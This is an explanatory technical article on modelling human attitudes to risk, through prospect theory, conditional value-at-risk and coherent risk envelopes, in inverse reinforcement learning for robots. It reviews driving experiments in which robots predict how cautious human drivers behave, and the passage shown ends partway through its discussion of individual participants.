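# Risk-aware human models in inverse reinforcement learning and human-robot interaction

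## How robots predict people, and what risk adds

Robots that share roads or workbenches with people have to predict what they will do next, and most use a mathematical model of human choice. In the usual model, a person usually picks the action with the highest average reward and otherwise errs at random. Since 2017, some researchers have tried models in which people also respond to risk itself. For example, people may give too much weight to a small chance of disaster, or gamble to avoid a certain loss. The researchers hope that robots with such models will predict people better and get in their way less.

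In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) start with an autonomous car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic as a human driver approaches a yellow light in the opposite lane. If the driver brakes, the car can turn at once. If the driver accelerates to make the light, turning leads to a collision. Suppose a driver who accelerates has a 95% chance of making the light and a 5% chance of running a red. Let $b$ be the value of the time saved by making the light, $c$ the penalty for running the red, and zero the value of stopping. The expected value of accelerating is then $0.95b - 0.05c$, which is positive if $c$ is less than $19b$, so a reward-maximising driver's choice depends on the size of the penalty relative to the time saved as well as on the odds. Kwon and colleagues call stopping the rational choice at these odds in their introduction, but in their experiment,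 where they set the fines, they call accelerating the optimal choice at the same odds. Most participants in the experiment stopped anyway.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment: here, the positions and speeds of both cars and the colour of the light. An action is something the decision-maker can do in that state, and a reward is the number that the action earns there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write the classical objective as the expected return,

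$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right],$$

which is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over $H$ steps, averaged over everything that chance might do under the policy $\pi$. The driver at the light makes one choice with one uncertain result, so $H=1$.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. The uses they had in mind were teaching skills by demonstration and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

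Inferring a reward can help a robot act in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert driver, it learns to turn right at a particular junction, but not what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward may find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can use that preference to choose among new streets. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of such features, $R(x,u)=w^{\top}\phi(x,u)$, where $\phi$ lists the features of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and $w$ holds the unknown weights. The algorithm alternates between adjusting $w$ to explain the demonstrations and recomputing the best policy for the current $w$.

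Behaviour alone does not determine the reward weights. If every weight is zero, all policies are equally good, so the expert's policy is trivially optimal. Gammelli and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed, and the methods they describe each add an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. An assumption about how people choose helps narrow these rewards down, but if it is wrong, the error will distort the inferred reward.

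Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 130 dollars with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 104 dollars on average, yet people tend to take the sure 100. A robot that assumes people maximise expected reward can explain this only by changing the reward it attributes to them. For instance, it could conclude that a person who takes the sure 100 values winning nothing at less than minus 20 dollars, since at exactly minus 20 the two options would be equal: $0.8\times130-0.2\times20=100$. That conclusion might be true, but the robot would have reached it only because its model of choice doesn't include attitudes to risk.

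### The noisily rational model and its limit

Early robots often treated people as perfect maximisers. The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, relaxes this. Kwon and colleagues write it as

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\theta\,R(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta\,R(a'))},\qquad R(a)=\sum_{k}p_k\,R_k(a),$$

where action $a$ leads to outcome $k$ with probability $p_k$ and reward $R_k(a)$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The number $\theta\geq 0$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\theta=0$ the person picks at random; as $\theta$ grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability. The randomness stands in for limited time and limited powers of calculation. Researchers have used the model in reward learning, IRL and human-robot collaboration, largely, as Kwon and colleagues have it, because it is simple.

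For two actions $A$ and $B$ the formula reduces to

$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\theta\,[R(A)-R(B)]\right)}.$$

If $A$ has the higher expected reward, the exponent is zero or positive, so the exponential is at least 1 and $P(B)$ is at most one half, whatever the value of $\theta$. The Stanford AI Lab also says in its own summary of the work that tuning the coefficient never makes the lower-valued action the most likely one.

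In the example, the model gives the sure sum probability $1/(1+\exp(4\theta))$, which is 0.50 at $\theta=0$, about 0.40 at $\theta=0.1$ and about 0.02 at $\theta=1$. If 80 out of 100 people take the sure sum, the best fit is $\theta=0$. The fitted model then predicts a coin toss and captures nothing about how these people respond to reward.

Restricting $\theta$ to non-negative values is sensible. A value of about $-0.35$ would reproduce the 80 per cent exactly, but if the same people were offered a choice between 100 dollars and 130 dollars, both for certain, the fitted model would put the probability of their choosing the larger sum at about 3 in 100,000. The problem is therefore how the model scores the gamble.

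### Expected value, expected utility and models beyond them

The noisily rational model scores each option by its expected value, which is the sum of its rewards weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility applies a curved function $u$ to each reward before taking the same average. With $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the sure 100 dollars score higher than the gamble, at 10 compared with $0.8\times\sqrt{130}\approx 9.12$. The sure sum also scores higher with any other power $x^{a}$ where $a$ is between zero and about 0.85. With any of these scores in the exponential formula, the sure sum gets more than half the probability for every positive $\theta$.

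The 50 per cent limit applies to models that score actions by expected reward in the experimenter's units. If most people choose the sure 100 dollars, that refutes this way of scoring but is still consistent with expected utility. Kwon and colleagues call such choices "suboptimal", which is a little loaded. The choices are suboptimal in expected dollars, but a person who values each additional dollar less than the last may have made no mistake.

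The case against expected utility as a description of people rests on other evidence. Expected utility is linear in probability, so a change of one percentage point should count the same anywhere on the scale. Maurice Allais challenged this in 1953 with an example in which raising a probability from 0.99 to 1.00 affects people's choices more than raising it from 0.10 to 0.11. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, ran a similar test with 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68 per cent preferred a certain 25,000 dollars to a bet that paid 25,000 dollars after a low result, nothing after a middling one and 75,000 dollars after a high one. In the second problem, both options paid nothing after a low result instead of 25,000 dollars. Under expected utility, changing a payment shared by both options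 should not affect the choice, whatever the curve $u$. Yet 77 per cent now chose the bet with the larger prize, and 53 per cent of the managers made both of these choices.

In a non-expected-utility model, the value of a choice is not linear in the probabilities of its outcomes. The two main models of this kind in studies of robots and people are cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which came from experiments on human choice, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which came from finance.

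### Cumulative prospect theory

CPT makes two changes to the average. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the outcome that they treat as neither, and each outcome gets a decision weight in place of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman's value function, with the reference point at zero, is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\geq 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & x<0.\end{cases}$$

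Exponents below 1 mean that a further dollar counts for less the further one already is from the reference point. A loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains. The weighting functions, for gains and for losses, are

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad w^{-}(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}.$$

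With $\gamma$ and $\delta$ at the values that Tversky and Kahneman found, these curves raise small probabilities and lower moderate and large ones.

The word "cumulative" refers to how the weights attach to outcomes. Order the outcomes from the worst loss $x_{-m}$ up to the best gain $x_n$. The weight of a gain is

$$\pi_i^{+}=w^{+}(p_i+\dots+p_n)-w^{+}(p_{i+1}+\dots+p_n),$$

that is, the weighted chance of doing at least this well minus the weighted chance of doing strictly better. The weight of a loss mirrors it from the other end:

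$$\pi_i^{-}=w^{-}(p_{-m}+\dots+p_i)-w^{-}(p_{-m}+\dots+p_{i-1}).$$

No outcome is more extreme than the best gain or the worst loss, so their weights are $w^{+}(p_n)$ and $w^{-}(p_{-m})$. The value of the prospect is the sum of weight times value over all outcomes. The 1979 version of the theory transformed each probability separately, so a person could prefer a plainly worse gamble. Cumulative weights prevent this and also work for gambles with any number of outcomes.

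Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates are $\alpha=\beta=0.88$, $\lambda=2.25$, $\gamma=0.61$ and $\delta=0.69$. The sure 100 dollars then has a value of $100^{0.88}\approx 57.5$. For the gamble, $130^{0.88}\approx 72.5$ and $w^{+}(0.8)\approx 0.607$, so its value is about 44.0. The remaining weight of 0.39, nearly double the stated probability of 0.2, goes to winning nothing, which adds no value. With these estimates, the gamble is worth the same as getting about 74 dollars for sure.

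Nearly all of the gap comes from the weighting. With the same exponent of 0.88 but the true probability, the gamble scores slightly higher, at 58.0 against 57.5. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had already named this pattern the certainty effect, in which people underweight merely probable outcomes relative to certain ones.

Kwon and colleagues turn these values into predictions using the same exponential formula as before. With a coefficient of about 0.10, the formula now gives the sure sum a probability of 80 per cent. With the same coefficient, it gives a certain $130 a probability of about 82 per cent against a certain $100. This favours the right option, but the probability is surely too low, because hardly anyone would choose the $100. Risk-aware scoring corrects the treatment of gambles but doesn't improve the formula's crude treatment of noise.

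Much depends on the reference point. Suppose the example involved losses instead, with a certain loss of 100 dollars against a loss of 130 with probability 0.8. The weight on the large loss is $w^{-}(0.8)\approx 0.67$, and the values are about $-129$ for the certain loss and $-109$ for the gamble, so CPT predicts that people will gamble even though the gamble loses more on average. In the original example with gains, the person might already regard the 100 dollars as theirs. The gamble then becomes a gain of 30 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.2, and its value is about $-21$, against zero for keeping the money. A robot designer who writes a driver's payoffs as fines and delays is also choosing a reference point, perhaps without noticing.

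When a prospect mixes gains and losses, the weights need not sum to 1. In the example just given, they sum to about 0.86. Tversky and Kahneman leave them unchanged in their 1992 theory. Kwon and colleagues rescale them to sum to 1, which makes their model a close variant of that theory.

The median parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 have become default settings. They came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory, who were each paid a flat 25 dollars. Over three one-hour sessions, the students chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts. Twenty-two of the 25 were cautious with likely gains and unlikely losses, and bold with unlikely gains and likely losses. Individual answers were noisy, though. When the same gamble came up in a later session, the two valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. For some pairs of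 gamble types, the correlation across people was close to zero, from which Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. They relied mainly on the qualitative pattern and offered the parameters as a compact description of it. Their weighting curve fits well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so a driver's 5 per cent chance of meeting a red light is at the lower limit of that range.

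### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR looks only at the bad end of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, begin with the value-at-risk at level $\beta$, the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability $\beta$. The CVaR is the average of the losses beyond that amount, so it is the average over the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of cases. They list 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as common levels, which correspond to the worst 10, 5 and 1 per cent. For a loss $Y$, they show that one can compute it without finding the value-at-risk first:

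$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\beta}(Y)=\min_{s}\left\{s+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(Y-s,0)\right]\right\}.$$

A tail fraction of 1 gives the expected value, and smaller fractions mean more caution. CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, meaning it satisfies four axioms, not all of which hold for CPT.

The example is easier to follow in terms of rewards, averaged over the worst fraction $q$ of outcomes. The sure sum gives 100 for every $q$. The worst 20 per cent of the gamble's outcomes pay nothing, so its average is zero when $q$ is 0.2 or less. For larger $q$ the tail also includes some winning outcomes, and the average is $130(q-0.2)/q$. This equals 100 at $q=26/30\approx 0.87$. The sure sum is better below that fraction, and the gamble is better above it. Reproducing what people do here therefore takes only mild caution by the standards of finance.

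Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper assumes that losses vary smoothly, so that no single outcome has positive probability. A gamble with two outcomes violates this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) defines CVaR both as the average of all losses at or above the value-at-risk and as the minimum given earlier, but the two formulas disagree for the gamble at $\beta=0.5$. The winning outcome is exactly at the value-at-risk, so the first formula averages over both outcomes and returns 104. The second counts only part of the winning outcome's probability and returns 78, which is the correct value for the worst half of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the definition to cover such losses.

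### What happens when the odds shrink

All three departures from expected value can explain why a person chooses the sure 100 dollars. A second choice, with both probabilities divided by four, distinguishes between them. The person now chooses between 100 dollars with probability 0.25 and 130 dollars with probability 0.2.

| Scoring rule | 100 for certain | 130 at 0.8 | 100 at 0.25 | 130 at 0.2 |
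|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 104 | 25 | 26 |
| Expected utility, square root | 10 | 9.12 | 2.5 | 2.28 |
| CPT, 1992 medians | 57.5 | 44.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| CVaR, worst half | 100 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

Under expected utility, both scores shrink by the same factor, so the order cannot change. Under CPT it changes because the curve $w^{+}$ is steep near certainty and flat in the middle, so a drop in probability from 1 to 0.8 reduces the weight much more than a drop from 0.25 to 0.2. Tversky and Kahneman count this reversal, the common ratio effect, among the major violations of expected utility that experimenters have found with and without real money at stake. CVaR over the worst half of cases gives both options in the second pair the same score. With a tail fraction between about 0.87 and 0.97, it produces a reversal in the wrong direction, from the larger prize to the more likely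 one.

Two models can therefore give a robot the same prediction for one gamble and opposite predictions for the next. An experiment that offers people only one set of odds may show that risk affects their choices, but it is weak evidence for any particular model of how.

### Predicting caution and being cautious

A robot can model a person as risk-averse without being risk-averse itself. Suppose the autonomous car assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting and 1,000 to turning into the path of an accelerating driver. A car that minimises its expected penalty should turn only if the chance that the driver accelerates is below 1 in 1,000. A better model of cautious drivers may lower the estimated chance below that threshold, and the car will then turn where it used to wait. A car that planned only for the worst cases might wait whatever it predicted. Kwon and colleagues likewise distinguish their method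 from making robots robust to human error by having them always act in a risk-averse way.

Other work builds human distortions into the agent's own objective. Ramasubramanian and colleagues train an agent to minimise a cost computed with CPT, so that it behaves like a human user in its place. Lepel and Barakat have the agent maximise a CPT value of its total reward, and assume the value and weighting functions are known in advance. Such an agent overweights rare events and weighs losses more heavily than gains. That may suit a system that acts on a person's behalf, but it does not test whether CPT predicts what people do.

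The car's threshold also shows why improvements in prediction and behaviour need to be measured separately. If 80 per cent of drivers accelerate and the car's model predicts 50 per cent, the prediction is poor, but the car is still right to wait. A prediction error changes the robot's action only when the robot's threshold lies between the predicted probability and the true one.

The value of experiments with risk-aware models depends partly on how much they improve prediction, and over which baseline. Setting $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ all to 1 reduces CPT to the noisily rational model, so CPT with its best parameters always fits the same choices at least as well. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters invite overfitting when data are scarce. An improvement is meaningful if it appears on behaviour that wasn't used to fit the model, and if the baseline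 was strong. Expected utility with a fitted curve would be a much stronger baseline than expected dollars.

The other question is whether the models capture attitudes to risk that change with the situation, as when a driver grows careful near a hazard or reckless after losing time. A fixed attitude can look like a changing one. A person with fixed CPT parameters will look cautious at some odds and bold at others, and Lepel and Barakat show that an agent maximising one fixed CPT value of its total reward may have to act differently depending on how much it has already collected. To show that a model has captured a real change, an experimenter would have to fit it to a person in one situation and then predict that person's choices after the hazard had moved closer or the winnings had grown.

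## Drivers following an erratic car

One of the first attempts to fit a risk-sensitive model to people used a driving game. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, asked ten people to follow a car that changed speed or moved sideways at random. From each person's driving, they inferred the person's goals and how the person weighed the lead car's possible next moves. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the method and ran a similar experiment in a more realistic simulator, again with ten people. The *International Journal of Robotics Research* published this longer version in 2018.

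Both studies use coherent risk measures, the class that includes CVaR, rather than CPT, partly because a driver seldom knows the odds that the car ahead will brake. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities ambiguity, and reserve the word risk for known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns, one containing 50 red and 50 black balls and the other containing 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. When a red ball pays 10 dollars, people overwhelmingly prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, and they still prefer it when a black ball pays instead. No single estimate of the unknown mixture explains both choices, because red and black would each have to make up less than half of it. A curved utility function can't explain them either, because the only outcomes are 10 dollars and nothing.

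### Coherent risk measures and the risk envelope

Majumdar and colleagues assume that a driver turns the uncertain cost of each action into a single number and takes the action with the lowest number. The rule that does this, $\rho$, has to obey four axioms, which Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999. For any uncertain costs $Z$ and $Z'$:

1. Monotonicity: if $Z\leq Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z)\leq\rho(Z')$.
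2. Translation invariance: $\rho(Z+a)=\rho(Z)+a$ for any certain amount $a$.
3. Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for any $\lambda\geq 0$.
4. Subadditivity: $\rho(Z+Z')\leq\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$.

Monotonicity means that a driver never ranks an action as safer if it costs more whatever manoeuvre the leader makes. Translation invariance means that a guaranteed extra cost, such as a toll, raises the assessed risk by exactly that amount. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every cost by ten does not change the ranking of actions, and subadditivity means that the assessed risk of two uncertain costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate assessments. Artzner and colleagues intended the axioms as a standard for rational assessment, so how well people meet them is an open question. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity also limit how much attitudes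 to risk can vary with earlier losses or the size of the stakes.

The axioms are useful because of a theorem about the form that $\rho$ must take. With finitely many outcomes, $\rho$ is coherent if and only if

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{j} q_j Z_j,$$

where $Z_j$ is the cost if outcome $j$ occurs and $\mathcal{P}$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. This set is the risk envelope. A person with a coherent risk measure behaves as if several distributions were possible and the worst of them were true.

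This explains the choice between the urns. Suppose a person thinks that red makes up somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent of the unknown mixture. In the worst case for a bet on either red or black, 40 per cent of the balls are the chosen colour, so the bet is worth 4 dollars, compared with 5 dollars at the urn with equal numbers of each.

The probability simplex is the set of all distributions over the outcomes. With three outcomes it is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one outcome. $\rho$ is the expected cost if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and the cost of the worst outcome if the envelope is the whole simplex. The envelope for CVaR lies between these two. For CVaR over the worst fifth of cases, it contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than five times its true probability, so a 10 per cent chance of braking can count for as much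 as 50 per cent.

When the envelope contains the true distribution, $\rho$ is never below the true expected cost, so the person can't be risk-seeking. Neither study requires the envelope to contain the true distribution, so a fitted envelope can lie entirely to one side of the true probabilities. It might then equally describe a mistaken belief or an attitude to risk.

### Cutting away the simplex

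In the simplest case a driver makes one choice $u$, and the observer already knows its cost $g_j(u)$ under each outcome $j$. The driver solves

$$\min_{u}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_j q_j\,g_j(u),$$

and the observer has to work back from the chosen action $u^*$ to the unknown envelope. If $u^*$ is optimal and isn't at a physical limit such as full braking, the envelope must contain a distribution $v$ with two properties. It is a worst case for $u^*$, and the expected cost under it has zero slope at $u^*$. Otherwise a small change of action would have lowered the worst-case cost.

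The observer doesn't know $v$, so it uses a linear program to search the whole simplex. Among the distributions that meet the slope condition, the program finds the highest expected cost at $u^*$, denoted $\tau'$. The driver's worst-case cost cannot exceed $\tau'$, so every distribution $q$ in the envelope must satisfy $\sum_j q_j\,g_j(u^*)\leq\tau'$. This inequality defines a half-space, and the observer discards the part of the simplex outside it.

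An invented example with three outcomes shows how much a single action can reveal. A driver picks a following distance $u$, in car lengths, before the leader accelerates, holds its speed or brakes. The best distances for these outcomes are 1, 2 and 5 respectively, and the cost is the squared difference between $u$ and the best distance. If the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a driver who minimises expected cost keeps a distance of 2. A driver who minimises the largest cost across all three outcomes keeps a distance of 3. Suppose the observed driver keeps a distance of 4.

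With squared costs, the slope condition requires the average best distance under $v$ to equal 4, so $v_1+2v_2+5v_3=4$. The most costly distribution of this kind gives acceleration 0.25 and braking 0.75, with an expected cost of $0.25\times9+0.75\times1=3$. Every distribution in the envelope must therefore satisfy

$$9q_1+4q_2+q_3\leq 3.$$

This removes five sixths of the triangle, leaving a smaller triangle around the braking corner in which every distribution gives braking a probability of at least one third. The true distribution is outside this smaller triangle. To choose either the cautious distance of 3 or the neutral distance of 2, the driver would have had to give more weight to acceleration or steady speed.

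Observing the driver act in a different situation cuts the triangle again. Suppose the best distances are now 1, 4 and 5, perhaps because the road is wet, and the driver keeps 4.4. After the first cut, the probability of acceleration could be as high as 0.25, and the new cut lowers that limit to about 0.15. The set left after each cut still contains the true envelope, so any error makes the estimate too large.

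Singh and colleagues prove that this procedure eventually predicts a driver's actions exactly, given strictly convex costs and infinitely many demonstrations spread densely over the possible states. The estimated set may stay larger than the true envelope, since two envelopes can lead to the same actions. In a simulated system with three outcomes, about 20 demonstrations brought the estimate close to the true envelope. Both the proof and the simulation assume that the person always acts optimally. If a driver brakes late through inattention, the method can permanently discard part of the true envelope. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if someone switches from risk-averse to risk-neutral driving halfway through, the method will still classify them as risk-averse.

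Usually the observer doesn't know the costs either, so both studies also infer the weights $c_h$ of features such as distance and changes in acceleration. The slope condition then contains products $v_jc_h$ of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. Replacing each product with a single variable $z_{jh}$ makes it linear again. Because the probabilities and the weights each sum to 1, summing $z_{jh}$ over the outcomes recovers $c_h$, and summing over the features recovers $v_j$. However, the linear program doesn't require the $z_{jh}$ to be products of one set of probabilities and one set of weights. Singh and colleagues treat the recovered weights as estimates and suggest trusting them more when they cluster tightly.

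### Preparing and reacting

Following a car involves a series of choices. In both studies the leader picks a manoeuvre at regular intervals and keeps to it until the next one. Majumdar and colleagues divide the driver's planning around each of these moments. Shortly beforehand, in the "prepare" phase, the driver moves to a position from which any of the leader's next moves will be manageable. Afterwards, in the "react" phase, the driver responds to what the leader has actually done. A plan consists of one course of action for the prepare phase and a separate reaction for every possible manoeuvre. The driver minimises

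$$C_{\text{prepare}}+\rho\left(C_{\text{react}}\right).$$

The driver already knows which manoeuvre is under way, so the preparation cost is known and can be moved outside $\rho$ by translation invariance.

An observer sees only part of such a plan. If the leader accelerates, the observer sees how the driver reacts to acceleration but not how the driver had planned to react to braking. Because the reaction phase contains no uncertainty, Majumdar and colleagues use ordinary IRL to estimate the cost weights from the observed reactions, then use those weights to compute the unobserved reactions. The linear program then works as before.

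The researchers tried this with a joystick game. Every two seconds the lead car kept its nominal speed with probability 0.65, moved to one side with probability 0.2 or to the other with 0.1, and sped up or slowed down with probability 0.025 each. A timer on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre. A score bar rewarded participants for staying close, and the instructions warned of large penalties for overtaking the lead car. After participants had practised, the researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another.

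Some participants dropped back just before each manoeuvre and closed up again afterwards. Only the risk-sensitive model reproduced this, and it still underestimated how far the most cautious driver would drop back. It predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, with an error about 30% lower in the best case. The arithmetic mean errors were nearly equal, at 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one, because the risk-sensitive model raised the error for one participant from 5.6 to 11.6.

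That person's estimated envelope covered almost the whole simplex, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the method needed more data. Pruning naturally fails this way when the observed actions provide little information, because it then removes little of the simplex and predicts the behaviour of someone who plans for the worst case. Without this participant, the risk-sensitive model's average error is about 13% lower than the baseline's.

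Singh and colleagues let the driver plan over two of the leader's manoeuvres instead of one. The driver now assesses risk in stages, so the cost of the later stage has its own risk assessment nested inside the first:

$$\rho_0\left(C_0+\rho_1\left(C_1\right)\right).$$

The pruning method fails here because each unseen reaction now depends on further planning about the leader's later manoeuvres, which in turn depends on the envelope the observer wants to find. The optimality conditions become nonlinear in the unseen choices, and the resulting optimisation problem is intractable.

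The alternative is a maximum-likelihood fit, which searches for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable. Singh and colleagues fix the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and fit only how far in each face lies. In their experiment this amounts to a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres, or eight numbers. They also replace the continuous choice of steering and acceleration with a short menu: 15 control trajectories for the first stage and 5 for the second, which a clustering algorithm extracts from the participant's own training data. The probability of choosing trajectory $a$ has the familiar exponential form,

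$$P(a)\propto\exp\left(-\theta\,\tau(a)\right),\qquad \tau(a)=\rho\left(C_0(a)+\operatorname{softmin}_{a'}\,\rho\left(C_1(a')\right)\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the rationality coefficient and softmin is a smooth substitute for the minimum.

This version tolerates mistakes because it treats odd actions as unlikely, not impossible. But the estimated envelope is not guaranteed to contain the true one, and the search may stop at a local optimum. The menu also removes much of the prepare-react idea, because each trajectory covers the whole interval around the leader's change of manoeuvre, so the modelled driver commits to one before seeing what the leader does.

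### Ten drivers in a simulator

The second experiment used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lane, with probability 0.1. The researchers told participants what the four manoeuvres were, when they would occur and that the lead car would not respond to them, but did not disclose the probabilities. They asked participants to follow as closely as possible, stay behind the lead car and avoid a collision. Participants had about a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for one minute to provide data for fitting the model and another for testing it. Singh and colleagues report results for 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds, which is slightly more than a minute.

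The baseline was risk-neutral maximum-entropy IRL, which in this setting is the noisily rational model with fitted cost weights. It had the same two planning stages and six features. Four penalise getting too close, falling too far behind, differing from the leader in speed and changing acceleration abruptly. The other two concern lateral distance from the leader and the edges of the road. The baseline could therefore represent some caution by giving more weight to closeness, and that feature is a curved function of distance. This makes it a better baseline than a model that scores expected dollars, though the researchers chose the curves by hand.

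Both models give a probability to every trajectory on the menu. The error for a segment is the average distance between these trajectories and the actual path, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced this error, with negative numbers where it did worse. The means are arithmetic.

| Participant | Following distance | Lateral position | Relative forward speed | Relative lateral speed |
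|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −2.7 | 5.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 12.0 | −0.3 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 10.4 | 22.5 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 9.8 |

Predictions of following distance improved for all ten people, by between 2.6% and 22.0%. The test segments were not used to fit the model, so the improvement was not just a result of the more flexible model overfitting the minute of training data. However, all participants faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so the model was in effect tested on only one course.

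It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from risk. Singh and colleagues place the main source of risk in the leader's acceleration and braking, and say that the two models perform comparably in the lateral direction. The lateral errors were small in absolute terms, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, but the mean percentage gain was as large there as for following distance. That is not what one would expect if the gain came mostly from fear of running into a braking car, although the leader's lane changes were uncertain too, so a distorted envelope could legitimately affect lateral predictions. In the joystick game, where the leader also moved sideways, lateral errors barely differed between the models.

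The comparison is also uneven because the baseline had fixed probabilities and fewer parameters to fit. It used the true probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which nobody had told the participants. A minute of driving contains about 40 manoeuvres, so a participant who counted them could easily have seen the leader brake 9 or 15 times instead of the expected 12. That participant would deviate from the baseline without being risk-averse. The risk-sensitive model had eight envelope limits to fit on top of the six cost weights, using the same 40 or so choices. An intermediate model, risk-neutral but with fitted probabilities, would have added only three free parameters and shown how much of the gain requires a set of distributions rather than just a different estimate of the odds.

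The risk-aware model may also do better partly because its predictions are sharper. Singh and colleagues fit the envelope and the cost weights but not the rationality coefficient, and the weights must sum to 1, so the baseline can do little to sharpen its predictions. An envelope that emphasises high-cost outcomes widens the differences between trajectory costs, which concentrates probability on fewer trajectories. Because the error averages over the whole menu of trajectories, a model with sharper predictions scores better whenever the trajectories it rates most likely are roughly right. Fitting a rationality coefficient for the baseline would have tested this explanation.

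### Three kinds of envelope

Singh and colleagues examine three of the drivers more closely. Participant 2, whom they call highly risk-averse, stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The fitted envelope gives braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, compared with the true 0.3, and gives acceleration a low probability within a narrow range. The risk-sensitive model's gain over the risk-neutral model was largest for this driver. When the cars were less than four lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 that the driver would brake, and the driver did. The risk-neutral model spread its probability widely, and some of its predicted trajectories closed the gap further.

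For the same driver, the risk-neutral model was more accurate at four prominent points in the test, when the cars were five to six lengths apart. In one case the driver accelerated harder than the risk-sensitive model predicted, and in another the driver braked harder. In the other two, the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about 1.5 seconds too early. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting of the envelope, and expect more training data to narrow the wide range of braking probabilities. They also note that the errors occurred when a collision was unlikely. Such errors matter less for a robot than errors made when a collision is likely, but the contrast is based on only a few moments with one driver.

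Participant 5's envelope was almost the opposite. It gives braking a very low probability but allows a wide range of probabilities for acceleration. Singh and colleagues call this driver ambiguity-averse and link the wide range to several times the driver braked early to keep a safe distance. The error in following distance fell by 13.3%, so the envelope captures something about the driving. But the interpretation is puzzling, because a driver who thinks the leader will hardly ever brake has little reason to fear a collision, and uncertainty about whether the leader will speed away seems a poor reason to slow down.

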